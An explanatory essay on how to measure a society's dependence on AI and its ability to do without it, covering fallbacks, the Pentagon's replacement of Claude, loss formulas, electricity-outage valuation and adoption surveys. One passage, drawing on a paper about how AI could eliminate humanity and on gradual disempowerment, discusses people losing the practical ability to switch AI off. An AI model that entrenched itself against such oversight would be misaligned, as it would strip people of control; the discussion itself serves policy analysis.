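# Measuring how far society depends on AI, and whether it could still do without it

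## What it means for a society to depend on AI

A society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) to the extent that it would lose essential functions, and be unable to replace them in time, if AI became unavailable. AI here includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and older, narrower software trained on examples to read handwriting or flag suspicious payments. Governments, regulators and companies have reason to measure dependence because it can build up over years without anyone deciding on it. The amount of AI in use is a poor measure of dependence, although it is the obvious one.

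A consulting firm whose staff draft every memo with a chatbot could ban the chatbot tonight and still advise its clients tomorrow. Its staff would write the memos themselves, but more slowly. Some companies have come close to trying this. After the US Department of Defense banned Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in early 2026, several defence technology companies began within days to tell employees to stop using it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

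The US Postal Service uses AI for a much smaller job, reading the addresses on envelopes. In the 1990s its machines could read fewer than half of them. Today they read about 99 percent, USPS (2024) reports. When the software can't read an address, the machine sends a picture of the envelope to a centre where an operator types in the address (USPS, *Chapter 2*). There were once 55 of these centres, with about 32,000 operators in total according to NALC, the letter carriers' union. Only the centre in Salt Lake City remains. If the reading software failed everywhere, every envelope would need a human reader instead of about one in a hundred, and a single centre could not handle a hundred times its normal load. Clerks could sort some letters by hand, so the post would not stop immediately, but most of it would soon pile up.

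The consulting firm has higher *adoption* (how many people or organisations use AI, and how heavily), but the Postal Service has deeper *integration*, because its normal sorting operation runs through AI. Integration includes AI inside products that a service has bought, which managers may not know is there. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms keep important services running through disruption, warns that AI often arrives inside a vendor's product, or through a team that builds it into a workflow, without anyone entering it in the firm's register.

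*Substitutability* is how easily a function can continue by other means if a given AI system, or all AI, is unavailable. The *fallback* is the staff, equipment, procedures and data that a service would use to run without AI. The consulting firm still employs the people who make up its fallback, but the Postal Service has closed 54 of the 55 centres that made up its own.

*Dependence* combines these. It is the loss a society or service would suffer without AI, given the substitutes it could bring into use in time. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defined dependence similarly, without reference to adoption. In his definition, one party depends more on another when it cares more about the goals the other controls, and less when it can reach those goals more easily elsewhere.

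### Swapping one AI for another

A service that can replace one AI system with a competitor's may still be unable to operate without AI. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented case of such a replacement, but it does not show whether the Pentagon could operate without AI.

Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to do so (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude inside military systems, told Scientific American that exchanging one model for another was simple (*How exactly does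 the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The slow part was replacing everything people had built around the model. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, ran on prompts and workflows that engineers had made with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Air Force Times (2026). Replacement systems also needed new security certification, which one contractor's chief executive expected to take 12 to 18 months.

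The move went faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the under secretary in charge, about 90 percent of classified work had gone to other vendors by 10 September. In early October, a little over seven months after the order, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. People who like a tool have some reason to overstate how hard it would be to lose, so forecasts of how hard it will be to switch should be discounted accordingly.

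But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI, since models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were available. The under secretary concluded that the department should never have relied on a single model. Having several models protects against a dispute with one vendor, but does little against a fault, an attack or a legal ruling that disables them all at once. The only evidence from this episode about working without AI is an official's comment to reporters that staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. The official did not say how much slower this was, or whether staff could have kept it up for a year.

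*The AI Resilience Gap* calls an AI component "degradable" if the service using it could fall back to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, within the service's *impact tolerance*. Impact tolerance is the longest or most severe disruption that the service's managers judge bearable. A component is "irreducible" if no workable fallback exists. Neither label depends on how many rival AI vendors there are.

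### Why measure early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

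*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it at scale and embed it in social and economic life. That embedding also makes the technology hard to remove, so both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. When Claude reached the classified networks in late 2024, the Pentagon could have turned it away with almost no difficulty. By February 2026, a Pentagon official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace it quickly because rival companies were behind in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

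To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended keeping decisions *corrigible*, meaning open to correction once an error shows up, and keeping alternatives available so that society never has to rely on one technology. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system made of many small units, which leaves more room to change course than a system of a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

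Measuring dependence belongs with this second kind of remedy because it doesn't require anyone to foresee what harm an AI system will do. Counting the people who could still do the system's job shows how hard it would be to change course now, and this can be done while changing course is still easy.

### Institutions that need people

Another argument for watching dependence on AI starts from how much institutions depend on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a motive to keep them educated and productive. A ruler needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an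 order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less, as an indication of what happens when this dependence weakens.

If AI does the work, the argument continues, the tie between institutions and people weakens everywhere. Competition pushes each firm and state to replace people, and those that hold back fall behind. People then have less economic and political power to resist further replacement. This can happen even if every AI system works as intended. In Emerson's terms, one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it, so people lose power over institutions that no longer need them.

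How strong is this? The mechanism is plausible and the oil states are a real precedent, though a loose one, since they also differ from other countries in many ways. The step from weaker incentives to permanent loss of influence is conjecture, and elections and courts might hold up better than the argument allows. Kulveit and colleagues themselves treat the size of the problem as something to find out, and propose metrics for it:

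- Economic: labour's share of gross domestic product, next to a separate AI share that counts as neither labour nor capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises; and how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
- Cultural: the proportion of widely consumed content that people, rather than AI, mainly created; how common and how deep relationships between humans and AI have become; changes in how culture is passed on; and tests of whether models can sway people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies.
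- Political: the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces; and whether traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

They also ask for early-warning indicators of feedback between these areas, and list the location of any tipping points as an open research question.

Most of these metrics measure how much of an activity AI has taken over or how much influence people keep, but they barely cover whether people could take the activity back. (RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed its own metrics on decisions that no person reviews.) The Postal Service's address readers would score very low because they make no corporate decisions and influence no voters. A music industry in which AI wrote half the songs would score high, although musicians could write next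 year's songs without it. Measuring dependence also requires measuring how well people could manage without AI.

### The right to switch off and the ability to do it

Laws and contracts usually leave somebody with the power to turn an AI system off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep this legal authority and physical access to the machines, yet find it increasingly hard to act because it has no workable alternative. They list six things that determine the practical ability to intervene: authority, the ability to locate the process, the ability to observe what it does, the ability to isolate it, how much important functions depend on it, and whether an independent fallback exists.

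A hypothetical benefits agency hands its claims decisions to an AI system, and the minister keeps the power to suspend that system on any day. In the first year the agency still employs 600 caseworkers who know how to decide a claim, so a suspension would cause some overtime and a backlog. The agency then stops training new caseworkers because there is no work for them. Existing caseworkers retire, and the old forms and manuals go out of date. A few years later the minister can still suspend the system, but doing so would stop the payments people use to buy food. That harm would be immediate and certain, while the harm from leaving a faulty system running is usually slower and open to dispute. A reasonable minister therefore waits, and the agency becomes even less able to decide claims without the system.

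In the Pentagon's case, the legal authority was very strong. The president gave the order, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet the six-month grace period was itself a concession to the department's dependence on Anthropic. In mid-March, its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some staff moved slowly, hoping the dispute would pass.

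### Is dependence a problem at all?

Modern societies depend on electricity far more than on AI. A city without power for a month would be in desperate trouble, but hardly anyone thinks cities should have kept their gas lamps as a backup. People come to depend on things because they are useful, and maintaining a complete backup for everything would waste a lot of money. On this view, rising dependence on AI mostly shows that AI works well.

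Much of this is right. The Postal Service had no reason to pay 32,000 people to wait for envelopes that machines could read. *Position*, a later version of the Kulveit paper, responds to a related objection, that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare. It argues that institutions served people only while they needed people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other work, it says, whereas AI may compete with them across nearly all work. That argument depends on how far AI replaces human work in general, so it does not help to decide whether a particular hospital or payment network has a problem.

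Dependence is normal, so the more useful concern is that a society could lose the ability to reverse it without noticing. Dependence on electricity is hard to overlook because power cuts happen often enough to show what fails, which is why hospitals keep generators. When people lose the skills behind a working AI system, there is no such warning, because output stays good for as long as the system runs. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this capability masking, where the savings show up at once but the loss of people who could maintain or replace the system does not. The paper has evidence from software development, where AI output still depends heavily on human judgement. It argues that the same applies to whole societies, but nobody has yet measured this.

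Recovering a skill may also take longer than losing it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a society that delegates a skill to AI, and finds a threshold of AI capability beyond which the skill collapses and then recovers far more slowly than it disappeared. In the model, undoing a decade of delegation takes centuries of practice without AI. That figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast, because it follows from the very low rate at which a lost skill reappears in the model, while real people can learn from books, recordings and retired colleagues. It is still believable that recovery is slower than loss, since an agency can dismiss its caseworkers in an afternoon but needs a year or more to train new ones.

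A high level of dependence is not in itself a reason for alarm. If the people who run a service know what they have given up and have decided to accept the risk, they are in the same position as anyone who uses electricity. The measures matter most for services where no one has made that decision.

### Warning in time

A measure can help prevent the loss of a fallback only if it changes before the loss happens. Such a measure is called a *leading indicator*, and its *lead time* is the interval between the warning and the loss. The *last safe date* is the latest date on which action could still prevent the loss.

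The benefits agency shows how the three fit together. Suppose it needs 300 trained caseworkers to keep essential payments going by hand. In January 2027 it has 600, has just stopped recruiting, and loses ten a month, so it will be down to 300 in July 2029. Training a new caseworker takes twelve months, so replacements must start by July 2028. If the agency takes six months to approve the money, the last safe date for the decision is January 2028, a year and a half before anything visibly goes wrong.

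An alarm set to go off when the number of caseworkers falls to 350 would do so in February 2029, five months before the loss. That would be too late, because a rescue takes eighteen months. The number of new trainees fell to zero in January 2027, thirty months before the loss, so anyone tracking it would have had a year to start a rescue.

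## Defining dependence as the loss if AI were withdrawn

The benefits agency can count its caseworkers to learn when it must act, but a finance minister can't use that count to judge whether the agency has a bigger problem than a hospital does. To compare them, the minister needs to measure dependence as a quantity. Its size depends on which function the analyst measures, which AI is withdrawn, for how long, and how far the service may adjust in the meantime. Two analysts who choose differently can report losses for the same agency that differ more than a thousandfold, even if neither makes a mistake.

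The function being measured should be something people receive, such as a benefit payment or a diagnosis. If an analyst instead measures the task the AI performs, such as scoring claims for fraud, the loss is nearly always total, because nobody else scores claims. Yet payments might continue for weeks without the scores, with somewhat more fraud.

### Which AI disappears

A *withdrawal scenario* is a description of which AI disappears, how suddenly and for how long. For most purposes, it is enough to consider the loss of one provider, all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), or all machine learning.

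Services have already lost individual AI providers. The Pentagon had six months' notice before it lost Claude, but customers who lost Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 had none. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June and barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, and general access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built the models into their production work stopped mid-task, and that existing continuity frameworks had not allowed for a supplier that still works but may not legally serve its customers.

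The June episode is weak evidence about dependence, though. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and its older models stayed available, so most customers could presumably go back to those. The episode is more useful for writing scenarios, which should state how much notice users get and who loses access, since an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

No one has yet lost all frontier models at once. The closest event came in the same weeks, when OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anyone using this scenario has to decide how to treat open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines. A hospital that already runs one would still have the model after its developer stopped offering it.

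Losing all machine learning would also take away the Postal Service's address readers and the fraud filters that banks have used for years. It is hard to think of an event that would cause this. Calculating the loss in this scenario is still worthwhile, because it is the only one of the three that removes every AI substitute and so tests whether people could do the work.

### Adding up the shortfall

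The loss is the shortfall in output, summed over the outage:

Loss = Σ (Nₜ − Wₜ)

Here Nₜ is the output the service would normally deliver on day t, Wₜ is what it delivers without AI, and the sum covers every day of the outage.

Suppose the benefits agency loses AI after most of its caseworkers have left. It normally decides 10,000 claims a day. On the first day without AI it decides none, because the remaining staff are looking for old forms and getting access to files. From the second day they decide 3,000 a day by hand. The agency starts recruiting at once, but training takes twelve months, so the new staff don't bring output up to 9,000 a day until the second year.

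| Length of outage | Claims not decided | Shortfall as a share of normal output |
|---|---|---|
| One hour (of an eight-hour day) | 1,250 | 100% |
| One month (21 working days) | 150,000 | 71% |
| Five years (250 working days each) | 2,753,000 | 22% |

The total loss grows with the length of the outage, while the average daily loss shrinks. Neither figure is enough alone. The average shortfall of 22 percent, for example, doesn't show that seven in ten claimants get no decision in the first year. The one-hour outage barely matters, because the AI can clear the queue once it comes back. A power station can't make up a missed hour this way, so an analyst should state whether late output counts as lost. If the agency keeps output up by paying overtime, the formula shows no loss, so the analyst has to add the overtime as a separate cost.

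The recovery in the second year depends on the fourth choice, how much adjustment to allow. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model how a shortage of one input spreads through an economy, and distinguish four time horizons by what can change:

- In the short run nothing can. Firms keep their suppliers, workers and methods, and each customer of a disrupted supplier gets the same percentage cut.
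- In the medium run prices move, so scarce inputs go to whoever values them most, but workers stay where they are.
- In the long run workers can change jobs too.
- In the very long run firms can also adopt new methods.

The agency's first month without AI is the short run, because it can use only the staff it already has. In the long run it can recruit, and in the very long run the benefit rules can be simplified so that a clerk can apply them unaided. Even switching to another AI can involve more than one time horizon. Scientific American expected retraining the Pentagon's staff to take much longer than replacing the model.

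Elliott and Jackson's example of computer chips illustrates how much the loss depends on the time the economy has to adjust. The world spends about $500 billion a year on integrated circuits. If chip-making becomes 5 percent less productive and the economy has time to adjust, the cost is about $25 billion, because buyers pay roughly 5 percent more for chips. In the short run, a 5 percent shortage of chips halts production of 5 percent of the goods that contain them. All goods containing chips are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion.

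### Why spending is a poor guide

The $25 billion figure comes from Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in an input's productivity changes GDP, to first order, by the size of that change multiplied by the input's sales as a share of GDP. If AI sales were 2 percent of GDP and AI became 1 percent less productive, GDP would fall by about 0.02 percent. Buyers could make up for the lower productivity by using 1 percent more AI at today's price, which would cost them an extra 1 percent of what they already spend on it.

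This is the best argument for measuring dependence by spending, but it holds only for small changes, and a withdrawal would be a large one. Sales by the whole US electricity industry and by Walmart each equal roughly 3 percent of GDP, according to EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, yet hardly anyone would expect a national blackout to do as little damage as Walmart closing. In a 2013 speech quoted by Elliott and Jackson, the economist Larry Summers said that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy". He imagined colleagues mistakenly reasoning that, because electricity is 4 percent of the economy, losing 80 percent of it could reduce output by no more than about 3 percent.

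Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out the effects of larger changes. These depend on details that Hulten's theorem can leave out, including how easily other inputs can replace the missing one and how industries supply each other. When an input is hard to replace, each further unit lost reduces output more than the last, so the theorem understates the effect of a large loss, possibly by a great deal.

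Spending can also be a misleading measure of dependence. If a price war halved the price of AI and firms used the same amount as before, AI's share of spending would halve but their dependence would not change. Basic computer chips can sell for a few cents each, but a shortage of them during the pandemic stalled production of many goods. Usage share gives a request to polish a birthday message the same weight as a request to route an ambulance. Market share is a similarly incomplete measure of power in the AI supply chain, because a country's power over a bottleneck also depends on switching costs, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

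### A worked example

A standard formula from economics shows how much replaceability matters:

Y = [(1−a)Lʳ + aAʳ]^(1/r), with r = (s−1)/s

Y is the economy's output, A is the amount of AI in use, and L is everything else that goes into production, mainly people and their other equipment. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. AI's share of spending today is a, set here at 0.02 for illustration. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, describes how easily AI and the other inputs can replace each other. If AI becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the other inputs, firms cut their use of AI relative to those inputs by about s percent. At s = 0, firms need both in fixed proportions, as each car needs one steering wheel.

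Suppose the economy loses 90 percent of its AI, so A = 0.1, and L stays at 1. With s = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.98 + 0.02/0.1) = 1/1.18, or about 0.85, so output falls by about 15 percent. The table gives the fall in output for other values of s and for smaller losses of AI. At s = 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, so its limiting form applies, which is Y = Aᵃ when L = 1.

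| Elasticity s | 1% of AI lost | 10% lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.21% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.21% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.22% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.26% | 6.3% | 73% |

Hulten's theorem holds almost exactly in the column for a 1 percent loss, where s makes no visible difference. In the 90 percent column, the same 2 percent share of spending can mean a mild recession or a collapse, depending on s.

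AI's 2 percent share reflects how plentiful AI is today, and it changes as AI becomes scarce. At s = 2, firms switch away from AI, and its share drops to 0.6 percent. At s = 0.5, they bid for what is left, and its share rises to 17 percent. At s = 0.2, its share rises to more than 99 percent, because the shortage of AI limits nearly everything else.

Even if AI has added little to output so far, losing it could still reduce output a lot. At s = 0.5, ten times as much AI would raise output by only 1.8 percent, but a tenth as much would lower it by 15 percent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) describes production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link, which slows the gains from AI but means that damage to any one link causes large losses.

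Estimates of s for the materials and services that US firms buy from each other are mostly below 1, according to *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026). Jones and Tonetti, who model automation in the US economy, also put the elasticity between tasks below 1. Both findings suggest that the lower rows are more realistic, but neither concerns the withdrawal of AI. Much of what people now do with chatbots, such as drafting memos, is easy to do by other means and probably belongs in the top row.

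The example also makes some strong assumptions. It uses one value of s for the whole economy, so it averages a consulting firm with a payment network. It keeps L at 1, which means everyone stays in work and is as capable as before. If people have lost the skills to do a job without AI, the true loss is larger. And for any s of 1 or less, the formula gives zero output when AI is completely withdrawn (A = 0), which is not believable for an economy that ran on very little AI fifteen years ago.

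### Time to adjust

The elasticity rises as people get time to find other suppliers, retrain and redesign their work. Elliott and Jackson cite two studies of supply disruptions that fit this pattern. Firms could hardly replace the missing inputs over a single quarter (s below 1), but could replace them to some extent over a year (s a little above 1). An analyst might therefore use s = 0.2 for the first weeks of a withdrawal, 0.5 for the first year and 2 after five years, which would give shortfalls of 73, 15 and 2.7 percent. Economists varied s in much this way when they forecast what Germany would lose without Russian energy. For AI, the values would have to come from trials in working services.

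Time before a withdrawal probably has the opposite effect. As caseworkers leave or lose practice, s for the first weeks after the withdrawal gets smaller, while AI's share of spending may not change.

Elliott and Jackson argue that even a low s doesn't capture the short run well. Suppose the factories that make some part close for three months because of a pandemic. The usual method treats this as a fall in productivity to three quarters of normal and assumes that workers can move into making the part. In a real pandemic those workers would have to stay at home, and the economy would lose up to a quarter of the year's output of everything that needs the part.

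For such cases they derive an upper limit on the loss of GDP, which is the proportion of the input lost multiplied by the share of GDP made up of final goods that use the input anywhere in their supply chain. If AI were used somewhere in the production of final goods and services worth 30 percent of GDP, a 90 percent loss of AI could reduce GDP by up to 27 percent. The limit treats every use as essential, so for AI it will usually be too high. The loss reaches the limit when every producer of the missing input is hit and all makers of a given product need the same inputs. If some banks can still check payments by hand, or buy their AI from an unaffected company, the loss is smaller. To calculate the limit, an analyst has to know which products have AI in their supply chains, and spending figures don't show that.

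### Pricing an interruption

Electricity regulators have long had a similar problem, because a customer's bill is a poor measure of what a blackout would cost them. Regulators use the *value of lost load*, which Schröder and Kuckshinrichs's *Value of Lost Load* describes as a monetary indicator of the costs of a supply interruption. It is the cost of an outage divided by the electricity that customers would have used during it.

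Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) used a survey to estimate the cost of losing power in most of Texas. Each respondent considered eight hypothetical power cuts that differed in season, time of day, length and warning. Brattle used the answers to estimate what households would pay to avoid each cut and what it would cost businesses. It estimated that households valued avoiding a one-hour cut on a weekday afternoon at $3,964 per megawatt-hour. Texas households were paying roughly $150 per megawatt-hour at the time, so the estimated loss from an interruption was more than 20 times what they paid for the same amount of electricity.

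For all customers together, the value was $35,685 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage, $10,435 for eight hours and $13,581 for sixteen. The totals for each megawatt cut off are about $36,000, $83,000 and $217,000. The second eight hours cost more than the first eight, perhaps because food spoils and businesses lose a second shift. No single hourly price fits all three outages. A literature review published by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2015), criticises estimates based on economic output for assuming that cost rises linearly with duration. Australia's energy regulator commissioned a separate study of widespread and long outages, ACIL Allen's *Value of Customer Reliability for Widespread and Long Duration Outages*.

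Estimates of the loss from withdrawing AI should distinguish withdrawals with advance warning from those without. European regulators make the same distinction for electricity, separating the value of lost load from the "value of lack of adequacy", which is what the missing electricity is worth to consumers who had a day's warning (CEPA).

The electricity studies also show that dividing losses by consumption can mislead. In Texas, the value for small businesses was $666,907 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour cut, largely because they use so little electricity. In Great Britain, NERA found that customers cared more about avoiding power cuts in winter than in summer, yet the winter value per megawatt-hour was lower because they use more electricity then. Loss per hour of outage is a safer unit for AI than loss per query, which would mislead in the same way. An ambulance service that consults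 a model 200 times a day may have far more to lose than a marketing firm that does so 200,000 times.

Surveys will probably work less well for AI. Most people have experienced a power cut and can guess what another would cost them, but a patient who doesn't know that software sorts the hospital's scans can't estimate the cost of losing it. Multiplying the shortfall in output by the cost of each missing unit is a better method. Suppose a delayed decision costs a benefits claimant £200 in borrowing and late rent. The agency's month without AI then costs claimants £30 million, even if the agency pays only £1 million a year for the software.

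## Measuring how widely and how heavily AI is used

Most published statistics about AI in the economy measure adoption, because asking whether an agency uses AI takes a single question, while putting a figure like £30 million on a loss takes detailed knowledge of that agency. The statistics come from surveys, AI companies' records of how customers use their products, and spending data. The results vary enormously depending on how adoption is defined. At the end of 2025, one reputable survey of American businesses put adoption at 18 percent and another at 78 percent.

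### The Census Bureau's changing question

The lower figure comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks. The sample covers employers outside farming, but not self-employed people without staff or public bodies such as the benefits agency. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one business in ten replies. The person who fills in the form may also not know what colleagues use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 10 to 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025.

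In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", and 3.7 percent said yes, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. By autumn 2025 about 10 percent did. That November the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the next result was about 17 percent. The jump came mainly from the new wording, which let firms count AI they used for marketing or accounts. The old wording had also confused people. The payments company Ramp pointed out in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a software company doesn't make goods in the way a factory does, so it was unclear how it should answer.

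A trend read across the change badly overstates growth. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share that reported using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October 2026, according to averages that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compiled in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share more than tripled, but about 18 of the 29 points arose between September and February, the period that includes the change, and about 11 arose after it.

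Some of the 18-point increase is probably real growth, because five months passed. After February the figure rose by 11 points in eight months, or about 1.4 points a month. If it rose equally fast during the five-month gap, about 7 of the 18 points were growth and the other 11 came from the change in definition. If it didn't rise at all, all 18 came from the change in definition. On these assumptions, the new wording accounts for about 60 to 100 percent of the apparent increase.

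A single conversion factor can't correct the series for the change in wording, because the effect differs by industry. Allen calculates that the new wording raised reported adoption by 47 percent in professional services (from about 23 to 33 percent of firms) and by 159 percent in manufacturing (from about 5 to 12 percent). The increase was presumably larger in manufacturing because manufacturers had been using AI in the office and not on the production line.

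Even the Census Bureau's new, broader question may miss a lot of AI use. The main European survey shows firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. If the same pattern held in America, where 7 percent of firms used AI in production in early 2025, about 34 percent would have been using it for something. The Census Bureau's new question found only half that many. One likely reason is the European survey's list, since a manager who sees "speech recognition" may remember that the firm's phone system uses it. The extrapolation is shaky, though, as it gave 45 percent when the St. Louis Fed applied it to the October 2025 figure of 10 percent.

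On 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and notes that this was formerly called AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6 percent of businesses reported using AI in the last survey before the change, followed by 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

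The fairest way to test the effect of the new wording is to compare each result with the one from twelve weeks earlier, when the Bureau questioned the same panel. Measured this way, adoption rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two surveys with the new wording, and by between 2.1 and 3.2 points in the three surveys before it. The new wording has had no visible effect so far. In health care the figure fell by 3 points when the wording changed, but it had fallen by as much between January and February, when the wording stayed the same.

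### Asking workers and executives

Surveys that ask workers about their own use of AI don't rely on a respondent knowing what colleagues do. The Real-Time Population Survey questions about 5,000 American adults under 65 online every quarter. In November 2025, Allen reports, 41 percent of the workers surveyed used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. By early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used it for their jobs, against 32 percent of European workers, according to Brookings (2026), a Washington research institution. The question covers only generative AI, so a bank clerk whose every payment passes through an AI fraud filter could truthfully answer no.

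Since August 2025 the survey has also listed the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation and asked which of them the worker does and which they do with generative AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "widespread but shallow". Two in five tasks have adoption rates above 20 percent, but none exceeds 70 percent.

This is mildly reassuring about dependence. For every task in the survey, at least three in ten of the people who do it still do it without generative AI. A society that lost AI could learn from them, though they may not work for the employers or in the cities that need them. But Bick and colleagues find that whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the person than on the task, and that people who have used it for six months or more apply it to more of their work. If experience spreads AI from task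 to task, the number of people working without it will fall.

Executives report much higher rates of AI use at their firms than the Census respondents do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

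The 1.5 hours measure only executives' own use of AI, and most of the respondents were chief executives or worked in finance. The figure therefore doesn't show that most AI use is trivial. A fraud filter can check payments all night without the chief executive spending any time on it. Hours of use are a reasonable measure of AI as an assistant, but they miss AI that runs unattended, which may be harder to replace.

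### What gets counted, and with what weight

Suppose a country has ten payment companies with 1,000 staff in total. Only the largest, which has 910 staff and handles 95 percent of the country's payments, uses AI. Its AI software screens every payment it handles, and 300 of its staff also use a chatbot for two hours of a 40-hour week. The question "How much AI does the industry use?" then has at least five correct answers.

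| What the analyst counts | Calculation | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Staff employed by firms that use AI | 910 of 1,000 | 91% |
| Staff who use AI themselves | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Working hours spent using AI | 600 of 40,000 | 1.5% |
| Output that passes through AI | 95 of every 100 payments | 95% |

Real economies are lopsided in the same way. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce, and they use AI most. The Atlanta Fed's 78 percent figure for late 2025, based on a survey of executives, is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, while the Census Bureau's 18 percent is the share of firms that use it. Allen suggests that this difference in measurement, together with the larger firms in the Atlanta sample, probably explains a considerable part of the gap.

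Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. Most of the rest must come from who answers and how they read the question. Allen mentions that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI, and that Census respondents may still think the question refers to substantial use. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

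The measure in the last row of the table is the most useful for measuring dependence, because withdrawing AI would reduce output, but none of these surveys reports it. Weighting by output would probably raise the Census figure, since adoption is high in finance and professional services, where output per worker is also high. In May 2026, about 34 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with only about 14 percent of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But an output-weighted survey would still count all of a firm's output even if the firm used AI only to write its newsletter.

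### What AI companies can see

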